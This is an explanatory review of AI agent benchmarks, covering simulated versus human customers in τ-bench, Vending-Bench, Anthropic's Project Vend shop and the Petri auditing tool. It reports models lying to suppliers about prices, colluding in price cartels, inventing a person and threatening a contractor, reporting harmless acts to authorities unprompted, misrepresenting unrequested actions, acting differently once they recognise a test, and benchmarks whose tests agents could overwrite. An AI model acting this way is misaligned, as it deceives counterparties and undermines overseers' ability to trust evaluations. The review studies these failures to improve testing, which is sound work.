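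## τ-bench and how simulated users compare with people

ThinkingBox has a language model play the customer, as τ-bench did. Yao and colleagues released τ-bench in 2024 to test whether an agent can learn over several messages what a customer wants and still follow the company's rules. Two research groups have since replaced the simulated customer with real people.

### A customer, a policy and a database

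τ-bench imitates a shop and an airline. The shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, and the airline has 500 customers, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks. The agent receives a written policy and a dozen or so tools. The tools enforce some of the rules, for example by rejecting a card that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply others itself, such as the number of free bags, which depends on the passenger's membership and cabin.

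The simulated customer has a private instruction that explains who they are, what they want and what they would accept instead. They see the conversation but not the agent's tool calls. The designers worded each instruction so that only one final database state could be correct. To find ambiguous wording, they ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks where the agent rarely or never succeeded.

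GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues tested, passed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks in a single run. Removing the policy lowered its score only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks, but from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks. The shop tasks are therefore a weak test of following rules, since common sense and the tools were enough for most of GPT-4o's successes.

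### The keyboard and the thermostat

In one shop task, Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. The policy allows one exchange per order and tells the agent to collect all the items first. An agent built on GPT-4o handled the request as follows:

1. Rossi mentions "a couple of exchanges" and gives his name and postcode. The agent finds his account.
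2. He describes the keyboard. The exact model is out of stock, so he accepts one without a backlight.
3. The agent gets his confirmation and exchanges the keyboard. The order's status changes from "delivered" to "exchange requested".
4. Rossi describes the thermostat. The agent finds a suitable one, gets his confirmation and calls the exchange tool again.
5. The tool returns an error because the order no longer counts as delivered. The agent transfers Rossi to a human, with a note insisting that it does.

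The run fails because the final database contains one exchange instead of two. Before changing anything, the agent should have asked Rossi what else he wanted to exchange. But if Rossi had named both items in his first message, the same agent might have passed. Success depends partly on how the customer presents the request, so it matters whether simulated customers present requests the way people do.

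Rossi also approved the first exchange without knowing the one-exchange rule. Yao and colleagues argue that real customers don't know such rules either, and that the agent has to handle that. They reviewed 40 failed shop runs and attributed four to mistakes or ambiguities in the customer's instruction. In 55% of the other 36, the agent gave a tool the wrong input or gave the customer wrong information. In 25% it made a wrong decision like the one about Rossi's order, and in 19% it left part of the request undone.

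### When the customer has to do something

τ-bench's customers can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose customers have to operate their own phones. The simulated customer has 30 tools for the phone, and the agent has 13 for the company's records.

In one task, John Smith's phone shows "No Service" because a program turned on airplane mode and dislodged the SIM card before the conversation started. The agent looks up Smith's account and asks him to check the phone's status. He calls a tool, sees that airplane mode is on and tells the agent. Turning it off doesn't help, so the agent asks him to check the SIM card and then to reinsert it. The signal returns, and the verifier confirms that the phone is connected.

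A program builds these tasks by combining small faults. It checks that each task's solution works and that the problem remains until the last step. It produced 2,285 tasks, from which the researchers selected 114.

GPT-4.1 passed 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks, but only 34% of the phone tasks, compared with 49% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models date from early 2025, so the scores don't describe current agents.

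The researchers also removed the customer and gave the agent all the tools and a written summary of the problem. Success rates rose by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 for OpenAI's o4-mini. Most of this gain probably came from not having to work through somebody else, but the summary also stated what would count as success, which may have helped.

Giving the customer tools also made the simulation more reliable. Barres and colleagues had reviewers read conversations and mark where the simulated customer broke its instructions, misused a tool or replied unnaturally.

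| Setting | Conversations reviewed | Any error by the customer | Error that made success impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Shop | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Phone company | 50 | 16% | 6% |

The simulated customer can read the phone's status from a tool, so the model playing the customer has less to invent. The drop in the overall error rate is convincing, but serious errors fell from six conversations with the shop to three with the phone company, which could be chance. If simulated customers made serious errors at the airline's rate, even a perfect agent would fail about one conversation in eight.

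### People in the customer's place

A simulated customer can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people in the United States who played the customer in τ-bench. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations, and each person filled in a survey afterwards. The agent was GPT-5.2 in every conversation with people and in the main tests with models.

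The researchers compared behaviour by counting words and phrases in four areas:

- **Style**, such as the length and politeness of messages
- **Information**, such as how many details the customer gives and how early
- **Clarification**, such as questions and expressions of doubt
- **Reactions to trouble**, such as frustration, accusations and changes of approach

For each measure, they calculated a similarity score:

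similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Here M is the model's value and H is the human value. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3% of people's, for a similarity of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a similarity of 7.

For example, when asked for a name and postcode to return an air purifier, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, compared with eight for the participant.

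An overall index averages the scores for the four areas with two others, which measure how closely the agent's success rates and the survey ratings match those from people. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Claude Opus 4, for example, scored 59.2, slightly below the much older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human scored between 47 and 67.

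The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues say that cooperative customers who volunteer information create an "easy mode" for agents.

That explanation is plausible, but realistic behaviour and realistic success rates don't always go together. The researchers grouped the tasks by difficulty and measured the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, the gap was 8.1 points, the same as the gap between groups of people, although its overall index was only 60.3. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap was 11.9 points. A developer who mainly needs realistic success rates should choose the simulated customer by this gap rather than the overall index.

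Asking a model to act more like a person did not solve the problem. In a trial on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and push back. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share with long dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

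### Ratings from people and from models

Many developers also use models to rate conversations. When GPT-5.1 completed the survey for the same conversations, its ratings exceeded people's by 55% of the scale's range for the agent's human-likeness and by 18% for overall performance. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. A company that used such ratings to predict customer satisfaction would probably overestimate it.

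People also disagreed with τ-bench's verifier. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the runs that the verifier marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the runs that it passed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the pass-or-fail grade misses much of what users care about. The verifier certainly doesn't measure some of these things, such as effort and tone.

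The disagreement is weaker evidence about whether the agent did the job, because participants had no answer key. The bank employee in the ThinkingBox example would also have reported success, since the agent told him it had upgraded his access. The database is better than the survey for checking whether the agent made the change, but worse for judging whether people would use the agent again.

### Different models and different groups of people

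In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used only τ-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. They first varied the model that played the customer, running all 115 tasks three times with each model.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

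A developer who switched the simulated customer from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 could report a nine-point gain without improving the agent. Two τ-bench scores are therefore comparable only if the same model simulated the customer.

The researchers then recruited nine groups of people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Eight groups had about 40 people each, and one had 22. Each person attempted four of 18 tasks. To choose the 18, the researchers had run each task five times with a simulated customer and picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%.

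The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants and 50% of the time with simulated customers on the same tasks. The gap averaged 15.1 points when the tasks were grouped into six levels by the agent's success rate with simulated customers. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, its success rate with Americans was only 39.0%.

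Some of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers selected them, since an agent can fail a task five times in a row through bad luck. If every true success rate were equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of a task's rate would be 1/7 (14%) after five failures and 4/7 (57%) after three successes in five runs. On this assumption, luck explains almost half of the gap on the hardest tasks but very little of the gap at the 60% level. Each level also has just three tasks, so one unusual task can change the result.

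The table compares participants aged 18 to 34.

| Group | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |

The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance. Within the United States, across all ages, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the difference was 19 percentage points, although one of the two groups had only 22 people.

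All the Standard American English speakers in the comparison were White and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. It still found that the agent served one group much better than the other, which a single score from simulated customers would hide.

Seshadri and colleagues also instructed the simulated customer to use polite phrases sparingly. This small change moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level. The average gap shrank by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and grew by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. No single way of speaking will match every group, so developers may need several simulated customers, each checked against people from the group it represents.

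### Customers who act a part

Both studies kept the tasks, agent and grading the same and changed only the customer, so they give strong evidence that simulated customers can't simply replace the people who took part. It is less clear how well those people represent real customers.

Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human participants and 45 with simulated customers. They attributed 62% of the failures with participants to the customer alone, compared with 40% of those with simulated customers. Some of the participants' mistakes may come from acting out an assigned task, because they have to remember someone else's order, preferences and second choices. If so, agents would do better with real customers, who already know what they want, than the results with participants suggest.

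Screening may have affected the human results in the other study. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants played their part badly or answered the survey carelessly. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject unusual but genuine behaviour, the remaining participants would look more alike than people really are.

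The most important gap in the evidence is in comparing agents, because people talked only to GPT-5.2 in one study and only to GPT-4o in the other. If simulated customers raised every agent's score by ten points, they would still identify the best agent. But they would mislead a buyer if some agents handled short, incomplete messages much better than others, and testing for this requires people to talk to at least two agents. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated customers, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

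Both studies also used one English-language benchmark about customer service. People may behave differently when they ask an agent for help with programming or a medical question.

### A sound task and a sound grade

Replacing the customer doesn't fix any faults in the tasks or the grading. Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help developers find such faults. It separately requires that a task test the intended ability and that an agent pass when it has completed the task and fail when it hasn't.

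The checklist's task checks include whether the agent can access the answers, whether data remains from earlier runs, and whether an automatic solver can complete the task. The grading checks depend on the kind of result. A verifier that compares databases should accept every correct final state and look for changes to data the agent had no reason to touch. A third part covers reporting, including whether developers disclose known faults and estimate their effect. None of the ten benchmarks the researchers assessed met every item in that part.

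The faults they found could move scores in either direction:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer, programming jobs | Agents could overwrite the tests | A score of 100% was possible without solving any task |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Tests varied the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | Scores were about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | Changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score was 28 points too low |

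τ-bench's best-known fault, which lets an agent that does nothing pass 38% of the airline tasks, affects only 6% of the shop tasks. Zhu and colleagues count this as a failure of both requirements. The agent needs no knowledge of the airline's rules to pass, and the verifier doesn't check whether it explained the refusal to the customer. A few other tasks require certain text from the database to appear in the agent's messages, so an agent could pass them by sending the customer the entire database.

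Having several people solve each task, as Gaia2's annotators did, would probably not have caught the first fault, because they would all have agreed that the database should stay the same. Running an agent that does nothing catches it immediately and takes almost no effort.

Zhu and colleagues also applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in websites. One check counted a "sleep" command in the database's log as proof of an attack, even if the command had never run. Fixing the faults they found removed a 33-point overestimate of agents' performance.

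### How repairs change the scores

Barres and colleagues rechecked the retail and airline tasks for τ²-bench. Reviewers ran each task, stepped in when a temporary error would have ended the conversation, and rewrote instructions that were vague, too specific or open to more than one solution.

*J-tau* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Japanese, examined repairs to the tasks and the scoring separately. Strong models scored substantially higher on the repaired tasks because some of the original tasks had been impossible. Translation is unlikely to explain the rise, since scores on the unchanged tasks tended to be lower in Japanese than in English. The repaired scoring counted empty and malformed replies as failures, and small models such as Qwen3.5-4B lost a substantial part of their scores as a result. The original faults had therefore made the gap between strong and weak models look smaller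 than it was.

Counting empty replies as failures only partly fixes the problem. An agent that refused every request would also leave the database unchanged, and could pass the tasks in which refusing is correct. The verifier would need to check the reason the agent gave for refusing.

Faults in the surrounding software can matter as much as faults in the tasks. Liu's correction for ungraded τ-bench runs raised one scaffold's score by 13 points and closed its gap with a competitor. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes a similar case on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The company Z.ai installed a program whose absence had made the agent crash, and it limited the number of processor cores on a task that kept running out of memory. These and similar fixes raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%, with no change to the model.

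Z.ai also found 11 tasks whose instructions conflicted with their tests, and rewrote the instructions to state what the tests expected. Terminal-Bench 2.1, the benchmark's own update, more often changed the test to accept any correct solution. Rewriting the instructions is simpler, but it gives the agent part of the answer. The same choice would arise with impossible requests in τ-bench. Adding a warning to the policy that some requests must be refused would make those tasks easier, while checking the agent's explanation would preserve their intended difficulty.

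## Vending-Bench and Project Vend, the same business simulated and real

The τ-bench studies replaced one simulated part, the customer, with people. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents for safety, has had agents run a whole business both in simulation and in the real world. In its benchmark Vending-Bench, an agent manages a simulated vending machine. In Project Vend, which Andon Labs ran with Anthropic, Claude managed a real shop in Anthropic's office.

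### Suppliers, customers and money

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether agents stay coherent over long periods by giving them a job in which every step is easy. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It has to order stock, fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. It can search the web, send emails, and check its storage and bank balance. It instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human worker, to do anything physical.

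To buy stock, the agent finds real wholesalers on the web and emails them. Overnight, GPT-4o writes each wholesaler's reply, using facts about the company from a web search. The agent then emails an order with the products, quantities, delivery address and an account number to charge, and the goods arrive a few days later.

No model plays the customers. Once a day, a formula calculates how much of each product they buy:

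sales = base sales × price effect × day, month and weather × variety

GPT-4o sets three values for each product: base sales, a reference price and price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. The variety factor rewards a good range of products and can cut sales by up to half if the machine offers too many. The program then adds random variation and limits sales to the stock in the machine.

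Suppose a can costs the agent $1 and has a reference price of $2, base sales of 10 a day and an elasticity of −1.5. If the price effect is linear, raising the price by 10% lowers sales by 15%. Ignoring other factors, the agent's profit is $10 a day at $2.00, $10.20 at $2.20 and $9.80 at $2.40. The agent can find a good price by trial and error, but it never has to deal with a customer who haggles or wants something the machine doesn't stock.

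Each tool call moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours, and the agent can skip to the next morning. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours. The score is the agent's final net worth, counting its cash, the cash in the machine and the unsold stock at wholesale prices.

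### Results in February 2025

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person who knew nothing about the test played it for five hours through a chat interface.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
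| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the best average, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in one. One human run isn't enough to tell how much people vary. That run also covered only 67 simulated days, while o3-mini's runs averaged roughly 107. The human gained about $5 per simulated day and o3-mini about $4, so o3-mini scored higher because it ran the business for longer.

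Failed runs usually began when the agent assumed an order had arrived before it had. The supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and that morning the agent told its helper to fill the machine. The goods arrived later that day, so the helper reported an error. The agent only had to wait a few hours, but it often tried to solve a problem that did not exist.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action with one second's notice. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages writing that it was about to use a tool instead of calling it.

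These breakdowns did not coincide with the agent's memory filling up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling on average 51 days after reaching the limit of 30,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before reaching it. Doubling GPT-4o mini's memory to 60,000 tokens made its results worse. This is reasonable evidence that full memory was not the main cause, though it doesn't identify the cause.

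### Vending-Bench 2

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The company used what it learned there to revise the simulation.

In Andon Labs' new version, *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may now quote absurd prices or deliver something other than what they offered. Deliveries can be late, reliable suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. A run lasts one simulated year, and the score is the final bank balance. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

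The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported the newest scores in November 2026 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The table combines three of them with four that Andon Labs published in September in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Report used | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November | $15,515 |
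| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 |

The top two scores are $970 apart, which is less than the $1,074 margin of error on GPT-6 Astra's score alone, so their order is uncertain. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy would earn roughly $63,000 in a year, about four times the best score. Model fees for a year of business were $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol.

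A bank balance doesn't show why an agent did well or badly. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run several vending sites, tries to fix this by measuring parts of the job separately. A bank balance also doesn't show whether the agent was honest. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 took the prices it had agreed with a supplier, reduced them by about 21%, and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower prices. Andon Labs counts such a statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's input at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

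### Several machines on one street

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and cooperate, but each is scored on its own balance. In four games in September 2026, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. All three had earned more without competitors.

When the models cooperated, they often fixed prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes games in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

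Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5 when it ran a machine alone and had nobody to collude with, so its refusal to collude can't explain that drop. But the score doesn't reward obeying competition law, and a developer who trained agents to raise it could end up rewarding cartels. Andon Labs found this behaviour by reading the agents' emails and reasoning.

### A real shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes the project's first phase, which lasted about a month that spring. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office that consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. It chose the stock and prices, searched the web for suppliers and talked to customers on Slack. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shelves for an hourly fee.

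Claudius found suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for harmful ones. But the shop lost money, for several reasons:

- **Discounts.** Customers talked Claudius into discount codes and free goods. When one pointed out that almost all its customers were Anthropic employees, who got 25% off, it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.
- **Prices.** After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs and sold many of the cubes at a loss, which caused the shop's steepest fall in value.
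- **Missed sales.** A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Claudius said it would keep the request in mind.
- **Invented facts.** For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning, it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and it sent a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day, invented a meeting at which security had explained the episode as a joke, and returned to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

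### The second phase

Anthropic published a second report, *Project Vend: Phase two*, on 18 December 2025. In this phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser, keep records on customers and collect payment before placing an order. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

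Anthropic believes one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure, which required it to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic.

Claudius also got a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. The two sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". A third agent, which designed and sold branded clothing and other merchandise, was more successful, perhaps because its job was clearly separate from theirs.

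Employees continued to find weaknesses:

- One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until somebody mentioned a 1958 US law that bans trading in onion futures.
- After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered the employee who had reported it a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.
- During a vote on the manager's name, an employee persuaded Claudius that a colleague called Mihir had been elected as the real chief executive. The people supervising the project had to intervene.

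### Which failures the simulation predicted

| Problem | In the simulations | In the real shop |
|---|---|---|
| A false belief grows into a crisis | Sonnet 3.5 reported a $2 fee to the FBI | Claudius claimed to be a person and contacted security |
| Prices too low | GPT-4o mini outsold the human but earned less | Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss |
| Failure to restock | The usual start of a failed run in 2025 | Claudius reordered when stock ran low |
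| Bargaining | Only with suppliers | Customers won discounts and free goods |
| Refunds | Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 refused customers | The manager agent tripled refunds |
| Requests outside the plan | None from customers | Onion futures, a disputed election |

Vending-Bench's best prediction, published in February 2025, weeks before Claudius invented Sarah, was that an agent could lose touch with the facts and then act energetically on its mistake. The simulation could not predict how long the problem would last. The simulated agent's only reply was an automatic instruction to continue, and it never recovered. Claudius talked to people who questioned its claims, and it recovered within about a day.

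The restocking problem came partly from the simulation's design. The agent started work in the morning, but the program registered deliveries later in the day. In a real office, the person filling the shelves could have told the agent that the boxes hadn't arrived yet. Treating an expected delivery as a completed one is still a weakness, but the simulation probably made it look more common and more damaging than it would be in a shop with human help.

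Customers in the original Vending-Bench simulation couldn't bargain because they were just a formula. This was a larger omission than in τ-bench, where the simulated customers were too cooperative but could ask for things. Vending-Bench 2 adds demands for refunds, but a list of difficulties drawn from past shops won't include the new and unexpected things real customers say.

Agents in the simulation were too strict with customers about refunds, while Claudius was too lenient. One possible reason is that the agent in Vending-Bench 2 is told in its prompt that it will be judged only on its bank balance. Another is that it's easier to refuse a simulated stranger by email than a colleague who keeps pressing on Slack. The models also differed, so we can't tell from these two cases which explanation is right.

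Claude Fable 5.2 produced a different kind of artefact in November. According to 新智元, it recognised Vending-Bench 2 as a test and recalled the base sales, reference prices and elasticities from the original paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes its low score only partly to its caution. The model would have no such paper to recall when running a real shop, so this behaviour is weak evidence of how it would run one.

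Vending-Bench's formula also produces buyers for any sensible product at a sensible price, while a real business has to attract them. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents come up with their own businesses and sell to the public through websites. In early December 2026, the 15 businesses listed had made 12 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. New companies often spend money before they earn any, so these losses are weak evidence about the agents' ability.

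### A case comparison

The first simulation and the first shop used different Claude models, tools and instructions. A controlled comparison would run the same agent several times in both settings and change only whether the customers and suppliers were real. Project Vend's first phase had only one shop, so we can't tell whether Claudius had an unusually bad month. The second phase changed the model, tools, prompts and number of agents, and employees gradually tired of asking for discounts, so the improvement in profits can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

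The real shop was also partly staged. In the first phase, Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler, and Claudius's email tool could not send real emails. Claudius's customers worked for an AI company and immediately tried to make it misbehave, so it faced far more pranks than a shop in an ordinary office would. Project Vend is good evidence that such failures can happen, but it is not good evidence of how often they would happen elsewhere.

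Researchers could easily add a simulated user to Vending-Bench who makes the same discount requests that employees made to Claudius. They could then run the same model with and without this user and compare the profits. This would separate the effect of bargaining from the other differences between Vending-Bench and Project Vend.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI compared benchmark scores with real work differently, by giving agents tasks that people do in their jobs and judging the results by hand. It had argued for this approach in an earlier essay, *how close is ai to taking my job*, because benchmarks kept running into the same bottlenecks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models this way on tasks from Epoch's own work.

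None of the models met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that rank highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

An index can hide such a shortfall because it summarises performance on tasks that are easy to score. A model can be good at reaching a known answer but poor at deciding what is worth reporting. An October test by the same researcher fits this explanation: according to Epoch AI's *Kelly Hong* page, frontier models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at more open-ended work.

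The result is therefore evidence that even the best benchmark scores don't guarantee work that an employer would accept. It doesn't show that simulation causes the shortfall, because the index and the hand-graded test differ in tasks, grading and required skills, and many of the benchmarks in such an index involve no simulated environment. Epoch's tasks and standard also come from one research organisation, and the same models might satisfy another employer. To isolate the effect of simulation, researchers would have to give the same agents the same tasks in real and simulated software and grade the results the same way.

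## Petri and models that recognise a test

Claude Fable 5.2 seems to have made less profit in Vending-Bench 2 because it recognised the test. Recognition is a bigger problem when researchers want to know whether an agent would lie, cheat or exceed its authority, because an agent may choose differently when it believes no real person is affected. Anthropic built a tool called Petri to study such choices and released it as open source in October 2025. In Petri, one language model, the auditor, makes up the user, the tools and the tools' replies as it goes along, so nobody has to program the apps. The model under test, called the target, acts in this simulated environment.

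### One scenario from idea to score

A researcher gives Petri a seed instruction, which is a short description of the situation to test. One of Anthropic's scenarios tests whistleblowing: whether an agent that finds evidence of wrongdoing reports it to outsiders on its own initiative. A run could go like this:

1. The seed instruction tells the auditor to make the target an autonomous agent at an invented company, with a routine task and evidence of wrongdoing deep in the files.
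2. The auditor plans the scenario, writes the target's standing instructions (the system prompt) and describes tools for reading files and sending email.
3. Playing an employee, it asks the target to summarise some documents for tomorrow's meeting.
4. The target calls the tool that opens a document. No such document exists, so the auditor writes one and returns it as the tool's result.
5. Several documents later, the target reads a memo about illegal dumping. It might include the memo in its summary, ask the employee about it or email a regulator.
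6. The auditor responds to whatever the target did. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
7. At the end, an LLM judge reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 for traits such as deception.

Trying out a new idea this way takes minutes of a researcher's time. But there is no database to check the target's work against, and the auditor has to keep track of everything it has invented, as the model behind C-World's tools did. The auditor also reacts to each target, so two models tested with the same seed instruction may encounter quite different events. This makes Petri better at finding behaviour worth investigating than at measuring small differences between models.

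### What the first audits found

Anthropic's first round covered 14 models and 111 seed instructions. On an overall scale of misaligned behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored lowest, at about 0.15. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and GPT-4o were among the highest, at 0.42 to 0.44. A set of scenarios with more temptations would raise all the scores, so they don't measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic also warned that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested, which complicated the comparison.

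The whistleblowing experiments are more informative because the researchers changed one element at a time. In the original scenario, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest average score of seven models, about 0.8, and GPT-5 the lowest, about 0.25. Removing the target's freedom to act on its own lowered scores the most, bringing GPT-5 below 0.05. Scores fell less when the company's leaders were not complicit or the "wrongdoing" was harmless.

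Some models tried to report a company even for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models were following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm. An improvised environment may encourage this, because the auditor writes it around a plot.

All these results depend on the judge. Anthropic advises researchers to read the transcripts as well as the scores, and its posts about Petri's first two versions don't report how often the judges agree with people. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made the results less dependent on any one model by using two auditors and three judges, each judge from a different company. Both auditors ran all 181 seed instructions on each target, which produced 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had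 requested and then misrepresenting them when questioned.

Three judges can make the same mistake, so their agreement would not show that they are right. Checking them against hand-labelled transcripts, as Meta's researchers did with Gaia2's verifier, would be a better test.

### How an improvised world gives itself away

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) names contrived events and inconsistencies as a key limitation of building environments from scratch. A real shared folder contains abandoned drafts, three versions of the same spreadsheet and years of irrelevant minutes, but an auditor that has to write every file may produce six tidy documents, one of which contains a confession. The company and its staff may have the stock names that language models often choose. Tool results may also contradict one another, for example if a search finds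 four files and the target then opens a fifth in the same folder.

*Petri 2.0* separates cues that come from the environment from cues that come from the task. Better writing can remove environment cues, such as inconsistent tools, implausible users and obviously planted temptations. Task cues, such as unusual authority or access to sensitive information, may be essential. For example, a researcher can't find out whether an agent misuses confidential salary data without giving it access to some.

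### Making the audits more realistic

For the second version, Anthropic added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages before the target sees it and requests a rewrite if the message seems implausible. Researchers also added background and more varied names to the seed instructions, removed statements that nobody was watching, and made the temptations appear later and less conspicuously.

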